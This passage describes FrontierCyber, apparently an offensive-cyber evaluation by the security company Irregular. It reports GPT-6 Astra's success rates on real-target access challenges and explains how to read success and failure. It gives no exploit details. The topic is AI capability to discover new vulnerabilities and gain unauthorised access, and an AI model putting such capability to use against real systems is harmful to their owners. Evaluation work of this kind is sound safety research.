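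In FrontierCyber, the security company Irregular tests a model on real software or hardware rather than on rebuilt flaws. The model gets a goal, such as a particular kind of access, with no planted flaw and no prepared route. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". Some of these challenges require the model to discover a new vulnerability, so success is better evidence of that ability than a CyberGym score. Failure is harder to interpret, because a target may not contain any flaw that would let an attacker reach the goal.
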